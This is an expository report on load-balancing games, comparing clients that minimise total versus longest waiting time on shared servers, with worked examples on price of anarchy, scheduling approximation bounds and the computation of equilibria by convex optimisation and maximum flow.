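# Total versus longest completion time when self-interested clients spread work over shared servers

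## Clients, servers and two ways to count waiting

A load-balancing game is a mathematical model of self-interested parties that share a set of servers, each of which slows down as it receives more work. Each party, rather than a central authority, chooses the servers for its own work, and that work lengthens the wait of everyone else who chose the same servers. Researchers use the model to study computing requests sent to data centres, packets on parallel network links, jobs on machines and shoppers choosing between crowded supermarkets. The model belongs to algorithmic game theory, the part of computer science that studies systems whose users pursue their own interests. Much of its vocabulary comes from scheduling theory, an older field in which one scheduler controls every machine and job.

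Every client wants to wait as little as possible. A client with a lot of work can measure its wait as either the total waiting time of all its work or the longest wait for any part of it.

### Weights, loads and the two costs

This report uses "client" for what the literature calls a player, agent, organisation or job, and "server" for a machine, link, resource or facility. Each client has a fixed amount of work to place, called its weight, and a set of servers it can reach. In *Two-Stage Facility Location Games with Strategic Clients and Facilities*, Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues (2021) put the clients on the nodes of a graph. Each client can reach only the servers opened on its own node or on a node it has a link to, and its weight represents the money it has to spend.

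Let $w_i$ be the weight of client $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be the amount of work that client $i$ sends to server $j$. These amounts cannot be negative, they are zero for servers out of reach, and for each client they add up to $w_i$. The load of a server is everything that arrives there from all clients:

$$\ell_j = \sum_i x_{ij}.$$

Waiting time grows with load. In the simplest version, waiting time equals load, so every piece of work on a server with load 5 waits 5 units of time, including its own service. In more general versions, each server has its own increasing function from load to waiting time.

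A client may divide its weight among servers in any proportion, which can give it a shorter wait than choosing one server at random. *Equilibria in Two-Stage Facility Location with Atomic Clients* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2024) studies clients who cannot divide their weight but may choose a server at random. If a client of weight 4 has two empty servers available, sending half its work to each gives all of its work a waiting time of 2, whereas choosing one server by coin toss and sending everything there always gives a waiting time of 4.

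Now the two costs. A longest-wait client, the kind in the 2021 model, looks at the servers it uses and counts the largest load among them:

$$L_i^{\max} = \max\{\ell_j : x_{ij} > 0\}.$$

A total-wait client multiplies the work it sends to each server by the waiting time there, and adds up the results:

$$L_i^{\text{sum}} = \sum_j x_{ij}\,\ell_j.$$

*Strategic Facility Location with Clients That Minimize Total Waiting Time* (Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik, 2022) brought this second measure of waiting into the same location model. It was already familiar from atomic splittable congestion games, in which finitely many players divide their work over resources and each minimises the sum of its work on each resource times the delay there. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) lists scheduling, routing and facility location among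 the applications of these games. Since a client's weight is fixed, minimising its total wait is the same as minimising its average wait per unit of work.

The first formula gives the same result whether a small part of a client's work or most of it suffers the longest wait. That suits a client whose result is useless until the last part comes back, as with a computation spread over several machines. The second formula suits a client who acts for many people. Skowron and Rzadca (2012) chose it in *Network delay-aware load balancing in selfish and cooperative distributed systems* because each organisation in their model forwards requests from many users, and a sum reflects those users' experience better than the finishing time of the last request does.

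The difference shows in a running example with two servers, A and B, where the waiting time on each equals its load. One client has weight 4 and can use both servers. The other has weight 2 and can use only A, so it has no choice. If the first client sends an amount $x$ to A, the loads are $2 + x$ on A and $4 - x$ on B.

Suppose the first client sends all its work to B. Every unit waits 4, so the longest wait is 4 and the total wait is $4 \times 4 = 16$. If the client instead splits its work evenly, A has load 4 and B has load 2, so its longest wait is still 4 but its total wait falls to $2 \times 4 + 2 \times 2 = 12$. A longest-wait client is indifferent between these two choices, while a total-wait client prefers the split. If the client puts 2.5 units on A and 1.5 on B, its longest wait is worse than with B alone (4.5 against 4) but its total wait is better (13.5 against 16), so the two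 types of client would rank these options in opposite orders. None of these choices is the client's best under either cost.

### Equilibrium and its price

Each client's best choice depends on the others' choices, so the model needs a definition of a stable outcome. The usual one is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no client can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. Because the equilibria depend on how cost is defined, clients that minimize their longest wait will generally reach different equilibria from clients that minimize their total wait.

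Clients who each choose the least loaded server do not always reach an equilibrium. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (Chen and Huang, 2025) studies jobs that pass through several stages and join the least loaded machine at each. This rule leads to an equilibrium when there is only one stage, but it may not when there are several, because a job can sometimes finish earlier by making a choice that looks worse at first.

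An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the system. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009; conference version 1999) compared the worst equilibrium with the best result that a central authority could reach. The ratio of the two is called the price of anarchy. A ratio of 1 means that selfish choice does not increase the system's cost, and a ratio of 2 means that it can double it.

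In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's smallest case, two agents each have one unit of traffic to send over one of two identical links. Suppose each agent tosses a coin to choose a link. This is an equilibrium because the other agent's traffic is equally likely to be on either link, so neither agent can do better by choosing differently. Half the time both choose the same link, which then carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The expected load of the busier link is therefore 1.5. A central authority would give each agent its own link, for a maximum load of 1, so the ratio of the equilibrium load to the best possible load is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that no equilibrium on two identical links has a higher ratio, however many agents there are.

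### What the client minimises and what the planner minimises

The central authority in that comparison is imaginary. Call it the planner. The planner, too, must decide what to count, and the two standard choices in scheduling closely resemble the client's. One is the makespan, the time at which the last job in the whole system finishes. The other is the total completion time, the sum of all finishing times. *Smooth Inequalities and Equilibrium Inefficiency in Scheduling Games* (2012) associates the total with quality of service and the makespan with fairness. When waiting time equals load, and each unit of work counts once, they become

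$$\max_j \ell_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \ell_j^2,$$

because a server with load $\ell_j$ holds $\ell_j$ units of work that each wait $\ell_j$. For the even split in the running example the makespan is 4 and the total is $16 + 4 = 20$.

In every state, the planner's total is the sum of the clients' total waits, and the makespan is the largest of the clients' longest waits. In the even split, for example, the first client's total wait is 12 and the second's is $2 \times 4 = 8$, which add up to the planner's 20. But clients who each minimise their own total wait do not necessarily minimise the planner's total, because a client who moves work to a server considers the delay to its own work there and ignores the delay to everyone else's.

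The price of anarchy depends on both the client's objective and the planner's. The client's objective determines which states are equilibria, while the planner's determines the score of each state and therefore the best possible score. If the planner switches from makespan to total completion time, the clients behave as before and only the scores change. If the clients' objective changes instead, the equilibria change but the planner's optimum stays the same. *Coordination Mechanisms with Time-Dependent Processing Times* (Borenstein and Tamir, 2026) defines a job's cost as its own completion time and separately defines the social cost by a chosen objective, in this case the makespan.

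A larger version of the coin-tossing game, in which $m$ agents each choose one of $m$ links at random, shows how much the score can matter. At this equilibrium, each agent expects a delay of $2 - 1/m$, less than twice the optimum of 1. But the planner's expected makespan, which is the expected load of the busiest link, grows in proportion to $\log m/\log\log m$, which has no upper limit.

Two options for the client and two for the planner give four combinations, and researchers have studied versions of all of them. Skowron and Rzadca's network of organisations combines total-wait clients with a planner who minimises the total. The other three have been studied in similar forms in routing, where a player picks a path through a network and the sum or maximum runs over the links of that path. *Bicriteria Optimization in Routing Games* (Busch and Kannan, 2008) surveys earlier work in which players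 minimise the sum of the congestion along their path while the system's cost is the congestion of its busiest link. It also cites work in which both the players and the system look at a maximum. In the fourth combination, players minimise the delay on their worst link and the planner averages over players. *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games* (2012) reports that Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden found a price of anarchy of 4/3 for this case when delays are linear in the load plus a constant, each player is negligibly small, and only a well-behaved subclass of equilibria is counted.

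A planner may also care about something other than waiting. In their 2021 location model, Krogmann and colleagues score a state by the total weight of clients who can reach at least one server. They prove that the worst equilibrium covers at least half as much weight as the best placement, however the clients divide their work. A price of anarchy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the clients minimised and what the planner counted.

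### The scheduling analogy and where it stops

In the 2022 paper Krogmann and colleagues explain their two kinds of client by analogy with classical scheduling. The longest-wait client resembles a scheduler who minimises the makespan, and the total-wait client resembles one who minimises the sum of completion times. If a client's work is cut into many small jobs of equal size, and every job on server $j$ finishes at time $\ell_j$, then the client's last job finishes at the largest load among the servers it uses, which is the first cost formula. The sum of its jobs' finishing times, each weighted by the job's size, is the second. Each client in effect plans only for its own jobs, a situation scheduling theorists had already considered. *Scheduling Problems with Two Competing Agents* gives each of two agents an objective that depends only on the completion times of its own jobs. The options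 include a maximum and a weighted total, and the two agents may have different objectives.

The weak point is the assumption that all jobs on a server finish at the same time. This holds if the server divides its time among its jobs in proportion to their size. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou explicitly say that an agent's delay equals all the traffic on its link if the link breaks traffic into packets and sends them in rotation. If a server instead runs jobs one after another, they finish at different times.

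In *Non-clairvoyant Scheduling Games*, Cohen, Dürr and Nguyen (2011) illustrate the difference with four jobs of lengths 1, 1, 2 and 3 on one server. Under proportional sharing, all four finish at time 7, so their completion times sum to 28. If the server runs them one at a time, shortest first, they finish at 1, 2, 4 and 7, for a sum of 14. With the longest first, they finish at 3, 5, 6 and 7, for a sum of 21. The last job finishes at 7 in every case. The planner's makespan therefore depends only on the loads, as the model assumes, while the total completion time also depends on how the server schedules its jobs. An individual client's longest wait, like its total, depends on the scheduling too. The owner of a job of length 1 may wait anywhere from 1 to 7, even though the server's load is always 7.

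Using a server's full load to estimate waiting time does little harm when work is finely divided. Skowron and Rzadca assume a very large number of equal requests, which each server handles one after another in arbitrary order. A request then waits for half the queue on average, so the expected wait is $\ell_j/2$ on a server of unit speed. Halving every waiting time does not change which of two divisions a total-wait client prefers, unless there is also a fixed network delay, as in their model, because queueing then counts for less relative to distance. A longest-wait client with many requests on a server will usually have one near the end of the queue, so the full load remains a fair estimate of its wait.

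The four jobs show the same thing if one counts finishing times by unit of work instead of by job. Proportional sharing gives $7 \times 7 = 49$, while running the jobs one at a time, in any order, gives 32. In general, the sequential figure is half of $\ell^2$ plus half the sum of the squared job lengths, and the second part becomes negligible as the jobs get smaller. Under this count, the order of the queue affects only who waits. When there are a few large jobs, each belonging to a different client, the clients care who waits, so the server's rule for ordering its queue becomes part of the game.

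## Setting the benchmark: what a central scheduler can achieve

A planner with a few large, indivisible jobs must decide which server runs each job and in what order each server runs its jobs. The order affects the total completion time but not the longest completion time.

Suppose a central scheduler has four jobs of lengths 1, 1, 1 and 3, and two identical servers that each run one job at a time. Two schedules stand out.

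| Server A | Server B | Finishing times | Total | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 1, 4, 1, 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, then 1, then 1 | 3, 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 3 |

The jobs contain 6 units of work, so two servers need at least 3 units of time, and a count given below shows that no total is lower than 8. No schedule reaches both values. A makespan of 3 leaves no room for a short job on the long job's server, and a total of 8 requires one there. (Selfish jobs can end up in either schedule, depending on the servers' queue rule.)

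The price of anarchy is defined even when the planner's best value is hard to compute. A planner can quickly compute the smallest total completion time, but there is probably no fast exact method for the makespan. For the makespan, it is therefore also useful to compare selfish scheduling with the guarantees of fast approximation algorithms. If selfish scheduling always comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best makespan, it does about as well as a good central algorithm.

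### Total completion time

A job adds its length to its own finishing time and to that of every job behind it on the same server. If a server runs $n$ jobs of lengths $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ in that order, their finishing times therefore add up to

$$n\,p_1 + (n-1)\,p_2 + \dots + p_n.$$

In a server's total completion time, the last job's length counts once, the length of the one before it twice, and so on. The total is smallest when the longest jobs have the smallest multipliers, so each server should run its jobs shortest first.

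The multipliers also determine which server gets which job. Together, $m$ identical servers have $m$ positions with multiplier 1, $m$ with multiplier 2, and so on. In his chapter in *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), Eugene Lawler matches the $m$ longest jobs with the 1s, the next $m$ with the 2s, and so on down to the shortest. For the four jobs above, the smallest multipliers are 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the best match gives a total completion time of $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 8$. A planner can get the same result without multipliers by starting the shortest waiting job whenever a server becomes free. If the servers differ in speed, the multiplier for the $k$th position from the end on a server of speed $s_j$ becomes $k/s_j$, and the matching works as before.

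Shortest-first no longer works when servers are "unrelated", meaning that the time $p_{ij}$ that job $i$ needs on server $j$ can be any number, because the jobs may have no single order from short to long. For example, a graphics job may be shorter than a database job on one computer and longer on another. The multipliers still apply, so job $i$ in the $k$th position from the end on server $j$ contributes $k\,p_{ij}$ to the total, whatever the other jobs are. The planner has to give each job its own position so that the sum of these contributions is as small as possible. This is the assignment problem, which also covers matching workers to tasks at known costs, and standard methods solve it exactly in time proportional to $n^3$.

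Suppose one job needs 2 units of time on server A and 5 on B, and another needs 3 on A and 6 on B. Putting them on separate servers gives a total completion time of $2 + 6 = 8$ or $5 + 3 = 8$. Running both on A, the shorter first, gives $2 \times 2 + 3 = 7$, so the best schedule leaves B empty.

A low total completion time benefits users. It also tends to reduce the storage that unfinished tasks occupy at any moment, as Bruno, Coffman and Sethi (1974) point out in *Scheduling independent tasks to reduce mean finishing time*.

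### Makespan on identical servers

Minimising the makespan is hard even with two identical servers. Partition is the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. If the numbers are job lengths, such a split exists exactly when the smallest possible makespan is half the total work, so any algorithm that minimises the makespan also solves Partition. Partition is NP-hard, so minimising the makespan is too. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem, one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

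In list scheduling, the planner lists the jobs in any order, and each server takes the next job whenever it becomes free. Ronald Graham proved in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966) that, with $m$ servers, the resulting makespan is at most $2 - 1/m$ times the best possible.

For independent jobs the proof takes a few lines. Let the job that finishes last have length $p$ and start at time $s$. Every server was busy until $s$, since a free one would have taken this job earlier. The other jobs therefore contain at least $ms$ units of work, and

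$$s + p \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i p_i - p\Big) + p \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)p.$$

The best makespan is at least the average load $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i$ and at least $p$, because some server has to run that job. Replacing both quantities by the best makespan gives the factor $2 - 1/m$. Graham's own proof also covers jobs that must wait for others to finish. He finds a chain of dependent jobs such that one of them is running whenever any server is idle. No server is therefore idle for longer than the chain takes to run, and even the best schedule needs at least that long.

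The bound is tight. On two servers, scheduling jobs of length 1, 1 and 2 in that order runs the two short jobs in parallel and the long one after them, for a makespan of 3. Starting the long job first gives a makespan of 2.

That example suggests the remedy, which is to sort the list with the longest job first. Graham announced in the same paper that the factor then falls to

$$\frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{3m}.$$

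Most of the improvement follows from the inequality above. Again let $p$ be the length of the job that finishes last. Jobs later in the list do not affect its finishing time, so we can delete them, and every remaining job is at least as long as $p$. If $p$ is at most a third of the best makespan, the last term of the inequality adds at most $\frac{1}{3}(1 - \frac{1}{m})$ of that makespan, which gives the new factor. If $p$ is more than a third, no server in the best schedule has room for three jobs, and longest-first is optimal. Jobs of lengths 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 on two servers reach the bound, because longest-first ends at 7, while putting both 3s on one server ends at 6.

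A planner with more computing time can do better still. Hochbaum and Shmoys found a polynomial-time approximation scheme for identical servers, as noted by Ravi and Tuncel (2015) in *Approximation Ratio of LD Algorithm for Multi-Processor Scheduling and the Coffman-Sethi Conjecture*. The scheme comes within any chosen factor above 1 of the optimum, but its running time rises as the factor approaches 1.

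### Makespan on unrelated servers

On unrelated servers the position is much worse. The standard method, which Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos published in 1990, starts by pretending that jobs are divisible. The planner picks a target $T$ and looks for shares $x_{ij}$, the fraction of job $i$ that goes to server $j$, with

$$\sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every job}, \qquad \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le T \text{ for every server}, \qquad x_{ij} = 0 \text{ if } p_{ij} > T.$$

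Without the last condition, a single job of length 10 could spread over ten identical servers and appear to fit within $T = 1$. The conditions are linear, so linear programming either finds suitable shares or shows that none exist. If none exist, no schedule has makespan $T$, and the planner tries a larger target.

If the linear program has a solution, the planner takes a corner solution, which has no more non-zero shares than there are jobs and servers together. So few jobs are split, and the pattern of splits is simple enough that each split job can go whole to one of its servers, with no server receiving two of them. Each server then has at most $T$ of work from the jobs that were never split, plus at most one extra job of length at most $T$, which makes the makespan at most $2T$. The smallest workable $T$ is no more than the best makespan, so using it gives a schedule within a factor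 of 2 of the best.

After 36 years, nobody has found a factor substantially better than 2. Schieber, Shachnai and Tamir (2026), in *Trusted Advice for Scheduling on Unrelated Machines*, report one small gain, to $2 - 1/m$, which approaches 2 as the number of servers $m$ grows. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos proved that getting below 3/2 is NP-hard, so the best possible factor lies between 3/2 and 2. Bruchhold, Mnich and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Schedules for Makespan Minimization on Unrelated Machines*, still aim to match 2 when they compute several very different schedules for the same jobs.

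It has helped little to restrict the problem so that each job has a fixed length but can reach only some of the servers, as clients do in the location models. According to Schieber and colleagues, approximating the optimum within a factor below 3/2 is still hard, and the known algorithm that beats a factor of 2 achieves about 11/6 but takes somewhat more than polynomial time. If every job can reach at most two servers, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of 1.75.

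Schieber and colleagues also traced much of the difficulty of minimizing the makespan to the long jobs, since short jobs can go almost anywhere at little risk. They supposed that the algorithm is given some correct information about one optimal schedule. If this information includes where all the long jobs go, the algorithm can get as close to the best makespan as one likes, provided the threshold for "long" is low enough. Even knowing only which servers run long jobs, but not which jobs they are, lowers the factor for unrelated servers from 2 to $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.732$.

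### When some jobs matter more

The total completion time loses its easy solution once jobs differ in importance. Give job $i$ an importance $a_i$ and a finishing time $C_i$, and let the planner minimise $\sum_i a_i C_i$. (Scheduling papers call $a_i$ the job's weight, a word that here already means an amount of work.)

Suppose a single server runs job 1 directly before job 2. Swapping them delays job 1 by $p_2$ and brings job 2 forward by $p_1$, which helps only if $a_2 p_1 > a_1 p_2$. The server should therefore run its jobs in decreasing order of $a_i/p_i$, importance per unit of time. This is Smith's rule, from 1956. When all jobs are equally important, it puts the shortest jobs first.

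The problem becomes hard when the planner must also choose a server for each job. Let each job's importance equal its length. The weighted total on a server with load $\ell$ is then again half of $\ell^2$ plus half the sum of the squared job lengths. On identical servers, the second part adds up to the same amount for every assignment, so the planner has to minimise the sum of the squared loads. With two servers, that sum is lowest when the loads are equal, and deciding whether they can be equal is again the Partition problem.

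Approximation schemes exist for identical servers and for servers that differ only in speed. On unrelated servers the problem is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within some fixed factor above 1 of the optimum. For years the best factor was 3/2. When a job's importance does not depend on the server, the current best is just above 1.3168, proved by Tong and Xu in *Cross-Shift Analysis for Unrelated-Machine Weighted Completion Time* (August 2026). The previous record was Shi Li's factor of about 1.36. When importance may vary from server to server, the best factor Tong and Xu cite is 1.387.

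Tong and Xu changed only one constant in Li's algorithm and improved its analysis. The algorithm first solves a linear program in which each server runs a mixture of possible sets of jobs, then randomly converts the mixture into a real schedule. Independent random choices would sometimes put several large jobs on the same server, where they delay one another. Li's procedure therefore sorts jobs into classes of similar size and makes jobs in the same class less likely to share a server. Tong and Xu measure the resulting saving more accurately by averaging over all possible boundaries between classes, and they used a computer to check the proof's final inequalities.

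On unrelated servers, the weighted total completion time can be approximated within a factor of about 1.32, compared with 2 for the makespan. When all jobs are equally important, only the total has a fast exact solution.

### Schedules that are good for both

A planner who insists on the lowest total still has some freedom. On identical servers with equal importance, the $m$ longest jobs must come last, one on each server, the next $m$ just before them, and so on, but within each group any job can go to any server. The planner might as well use this freedom to shorten the makespan. Finding the shortest of these schedules is NP-hard too. In 1976 Coffman and Sethi proposed a longest-first method that works backwards from the group of longest jobs, gives the longest job in each group to the server with the least work so far, and finally reverses the order on every server. They conjectured that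 it comes within a factor of

$$\frac{5m-2}{4m-1}$$

of the best makespan among schedules with the lowest total, and Ravi and Tuncel completed the proof almost four decades later. The factor is 8/7 for two servers and stays below 5/4 for any number.

The comparison leaves out schedules with a slightly higher total, which can have a much shorter makespan. With ten servers, 90 jobs of length 1 and one job of length 10, a lowest-total schedule puts at least nine jobs on every server and runs the long job last on its server, so the long job finishes at 18 or later. Giving the long job its own server and spreading the others evenly cuts the makespan to 10 and raises the total only from 469 to 505, or about 8 percent.

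Starting the shortest waiting job whenever a server is free achieves the best possible total completion time. This rule is also a form of list scheduling, so by Graham's bound its makespan is less than twice the best possible.

For harder settings, including unrelated servers and jobs of unequal importance, Stein and Wein (1996) proved in *On the Existence of Schedules that are Near-Optimal...* that some schedule is always within a factor of 2 of the best on both objectives. *Improved Bicriteria Existence Theorems for Scheduling*, by Aslam, Rasala and colleagues, describes the construction. It starts from a schedule with the best total and keeps every job that finishes by time $T$, where $T$ is the best makespan. It removes the other jobs and runs them after $T$ in a schedule with the shortest possible makespan. The removed jobs need at most another $T$, so everything ends by $2T$. Each of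 them originally finished after $T$, so no finishing time more than doubles. The argument requires only that a valid schedule stays valid when one drops the jobs that finish after a certain time, and that one valid schedule can follow another.

For the jobs 1, 1, 1, 3, the construction removes the long job, which finished at 4, and restarts it at 3. It now finishes at 6, for a total of 10. Both schedules in the table have a lower total and a lower longest completion time, so the construction is useful because it applies generally.

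Cutting at a better moment than $T$ improves the factors. Stein and Wein got both down to 1.88 this way. Aslam and colleagues treated the best-total schedule as a probability distribution over finishing times, worked out which distribution is worst for the planner, and obtained a whole range of guarantees. For every $\rho$ between 0 and 1, some schedule has a makespan within $1 + \rho$ of the best and a weighted total within

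$$\frac{e^{\rho}}{e^{\rho} - 1}$$

of the best. At $\rho = 1$ the factors are 2 and 1.582, and at about $\rho = 0.806$ both are 1.806.

These theorems show that good compromises exist, but the construction uses an optimal makespan schedule, which is hard to find. Using the factor-2 algorithm instead, Aslam and colleagues can guarantee only factors of 3.612 for the makespan and 1.806 for the unweighted total on unrelated servers. In *A Unified Approach to Scheduling on Unrelated Parallel Machines*, Kumar, Marathe and colleagues round a single fractional solution to control both objectives. If some schedule has a weighted total of at most $C$ and a makespan of at most $T$, they can efficiently construct one with at most $1.5C$ and $2T$. This guarantee requires that a single schedule can meet both $C$ and $T$. For the jobs 1, 1, 1, 3, a total of 8 is possible with a makespan of 4, and a total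 of 9 with a makespan of 3, but no schedule achieves 8 and 3. The factor of 1.5 matched the best then available for the weighted total alone, which Tong and Xu have since lowered.

### Why divisible work is easy

If the planner can cut jobs into pieces of any size and run the pieces at the same time, the Partition problem no longer arises, because any list of numbers can be split evenly if a number can be cut in two. When the servers are identical and every job can use any of them, the planner gives each server an equal share of the work.

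In general, minimizing the makespan means solving the linear program from the factor-2 algorithm, without the ban on long jobs or the rounding. *Distributed Load Balancing on Unrelated Machines* (Bernstein, Gupta and Wang, 2026) notes that linear programming solves this version exactly. If waiting time is some other increasing function of load, the planner can try a target $T$, compute how much load each server can take before its wait exceeds $T$, and check whether all the work fits.

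We measure the total as in the location models, where a server with load $\ell_j$ contributes $\ell_j^2$. This function is convex, so the total for a mixture of two divisions of the work is at most the same mixture of their totals. Any mixture of two allowed divisions is also allowed. A division that no small shift of work can improve is therefore the best overall, and a central scheduler can find it quickly with standard convex optimisation methods.

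When waiting time equals load, the division with the lowest sum of squared loads minimizes both the total and the makespan. None of the work on its most loaded servers can run on a less loaded one, since moving a little of it there would lower the sum. That work has to stay on those servers in every division, so no division can have a lower maximum load. In the running example of two clients with weights 4 and 2, the planner puts a load of 3 on each server. The makespan is 3 and the total is 18, compared with 4 and 20 when the larger client's work is split evenly.

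The two objectives again require different assignments if a server has a fixed delay. Suppose the planner splits 2 units of work between server A, where the wait equals the load, and server B, where it equals the load plus 1. Putting 1.25 units on A gives the lowest total wait, 2.875, but the work on B waits 1.75. Putting 1.5 units on A makes all the work wait 1.5, the lowest possible maximum, but raises the total to 3. Both problems are still easy to solve, but the planner has to choose which objective to minimize.

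## Computing the equilibrium when clients minimise their longest wait

A planner who could divide all the work in the running example would put a load of 3 on each server. Clients who minimise their longest wait reach the same loads without a planner. The client of weight 2 can use only A, and the flexible client, of weight 4, sends 1 unit to A and 3 to B. Moving work from one server to the other would slow the server that receives it, so the flexible client cannot get its longest wait below 3.

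### The equal-waits condition

Similar reasoning gives a test for equilibrium with any number of clients and servers. Suppose a client uses two servers with different loads. It can take a little work off the slower one and add it to the faster one. (If several of its servers tie for slowest, it takes a little off each.) As long as the amount is small, its longest wait falls. The same move helps if the client's servers all have equal loads but another server within reach has a lower one. At an equilibrium no client has such a move left, so

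$$x_{ij} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_j \le \ell_k \quad\text{for every server } k \text{ that client } i \text{ can reach}.$$

In words, all the servers that a client uses have equal waits, and no server within its reach has a shorter one.

Passing the test is also enough for equilibrium. Suppose a client passes it with a longest wait of $L$, but some other split would bring that wait below $L$. Every server the client uses in the new split would then have a load below $L$, although each had a load of at least $L$ before. No other client has moved, so this client must be sending less work to each of these servers than before. But these servers now hold all of its work, so it would have placed less than its full weight, which is impossible.

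The proof still works if we replace the client with a group of clients, so no group can jointly change its splits to shorten every member's longest wait. Game theorists call such an equilibrium strong. Harks et al. (2018) note that strong equilibria exist in a much wider class of games, in which work travels along paths through a network.

The equal-waits condition is the Wardrop condition, which is usually associated with very small users. *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* cites Wardrop's 1952 work for a game in which infinitely many players each control an infinitesimal amount of traffic. The condition also holds for longest-wait clients of any size. Splitting such a client into many small ones doesn't change the loads, whereas splitting a total-wait client can. For example, a longest-wait client of weight 4 has the same effect on the loads as four million clients of weight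 one-millionth that can reach the same servers.

The condition allows unequal loads when clients cannot equalise them. If the client confined to A had weight 5 instead of 2, the flexible client would send all its work to B, because A would be the slower server. The loads would be 5 on A and 4 on B.

### Equilibria minimise the sum of squared loads

The test recognises an equilibrium but does not find one. For that, Krogmann, Lenzner and their co-authors turned the clients' separate problems into a single optimisation problem. In their 2021 location model, Krogmann and colleagues choose the amounts $x_{ij}$ to

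$$\text{minimise } \sum_j \ell_j^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j x_{ij} = w_i,$$

with $x_{ij} = 0$ for servers out of reach. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ from server $q$ to server $p$ changes the sum by

$$2\varepsilon(\ell_p - \ell_q) + 2\varepsilon^2,$$

which is negative for small $\varepsilon$ whenever $q$ has the higher load. At the minimum, therefore, no client has work on a server while it can reach a less loaded one, which is the equal-waits condition. Conversely, no small shift of work can lower the sum at an equilibrium, and since the sum is convex, the equilibrium is a minimum. In the running example the sum is $(2+x)^2 + (4-x)^2$, where $x$ is the amount that the flexible client sends to A. It is lowest at $x = 1$.

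An equilibrium always exists, because the sum has a minimum. The equilibrium loads are unique. If two minimising divisions had different loads, the division halfway between them would have a lower sum, since the square of the average of two different numbers is less than the average of their squares. Each client's wait is also unique, because it equals the lowest load among the servers the client can reach.

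The splits need not be unique. If two clients of weight 2 can each use the same two servers, each server has load 2 at equilibrium. The clients may take one server each, both split their work evenly, or send 1.5 and 0.5 units to the first server and the rest to the second. Neither the clients nor the server owners have any reason to prefer one of these splits.

Squaring is only a convenient choice. In *Load Balancing in Hypergraphs*, Delgosha and Anantharam (2017) credit Bruce Hajek with showing in 1990 that the same allocations minimise $\sum_j f(\ell_j)$ for any strictly convex function $f$, such as a cube or an exponential. Any such $f$ rises faster at higher loads, so moving a little work from a more loaded server to a less loaded one always lowers the sum.

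If each server $j$ has its own waiting function $d_j$, we can replace $\ell_j^2$ with the area under $d_j$ from 0 to $\ell_j$. Moving a small amount of work between servers then changes the sum by roughly that amount times the difference in their waits, so the waits are again equal at the minimum, though the loads may not be.

Uniqueness depends on having finitely many servers. Hajek's counterexample is an infinite tree in which every server has one parent and two children, and each parent–child pair shares one client of weight 1. If every client uses the parent, each server receives the work of the two clients it shares with its children, so every load is 2. If every client uses the child, every load is 1. Both are equilibria because all loads are equal in each case. The sum of squares is infinite in both, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

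### Finding the loads

Standard software for convex problems can approximate the minimum. Krogmann and colleagues' method computes the exact loads when waiting time equals load and the weights are whole numbers. It determines the loads in order from lowest to highest.

For a set $T$ of servers, let $W(T)$ be the total weight of the clients that can reach at least one server in $T$. The total load on $T$ is at most $W(T)$, so the average load is at most $W(T)/|T|$. Let $\rho$ be the smallest value of this ratio over all sets of servers. Krogmann and colleagues call a set $M$ that attains this value a minimum neighbourhood set. In every equilibrium, each server in $M$ has load $\rho$.

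To see why, let $T$ be the set of least loaded servers in an equilibrium, and suppose their load is below $\rho$. Together they hold less than $\rho|T|$, which is at most $W(T)$. So some client that can reach $T$ has work on a server outside $T$, where the load is higher, and would move work to $T$. Hence no server has a load below $\rho$. The servers in $M$ also have an average load of at most $\rho$, so each of them has a load of exactly $\rho$.

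This accounts for all the work of every client that can reach $M$, so the algorithm can record the load, delete $M$ and those clients, and repeat on the remaining servers and clients. The deleted clients would not gain by moving work to the remaining servers, because the ratio never falls from one round to the next. If some remaining set $T$ had a ratio below $\rho$ in the second round, $M$ and $T$ together would have had a ratio below $\rho$ in the first.

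This example extends the running one with a server C and a third client of weight 1 that can use B or C. The possible sets are as follows.

| Set of servers | Reachable weight | Weight per server | Weight per server after deleting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – |
| A, B | 7 | 3.5 | 3 |
| A, C | 7 | 3.5 | – |
| B, C | 5 | 2.5 | – |
| A, B, C | 7 | 2.33 | – |

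In the first round C has the lowest ratio, so its load is 1. The algorithm deletes C and the client of weight 1. In the second round A and B together have the lowest ratio, so each has load 3.

Listing the sets is impractical for larger systems, since even 30 servers have more than a billion sets. Krogmann and colleagues instead use a maximum-flow calculation, which finds how much can pass through a network of pipes. A pipe runs from a common source to each client, with a capacity equal to the client's weight. Other pipes run from each client to the servers it can reach, and from each server to a common drain. Each pipe to the drain has a trial capacity $c$.

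If the flow fills every pipe into the drain, then every set $T$ of servers receives $c|T|$ from clients that can reach it, so no ratio is below $c$ and $c$ is at most $\rho$. If the flow cannot fill every pipe, $c$ is greater than $\rho$, because the equilibrium sends at least $\rho$ to every server and would fill pipes of capacity $\rho$ or less. In the example, $c = 1$ fills all three pipes, while $c = 2$ leaves C's pipe half empty.

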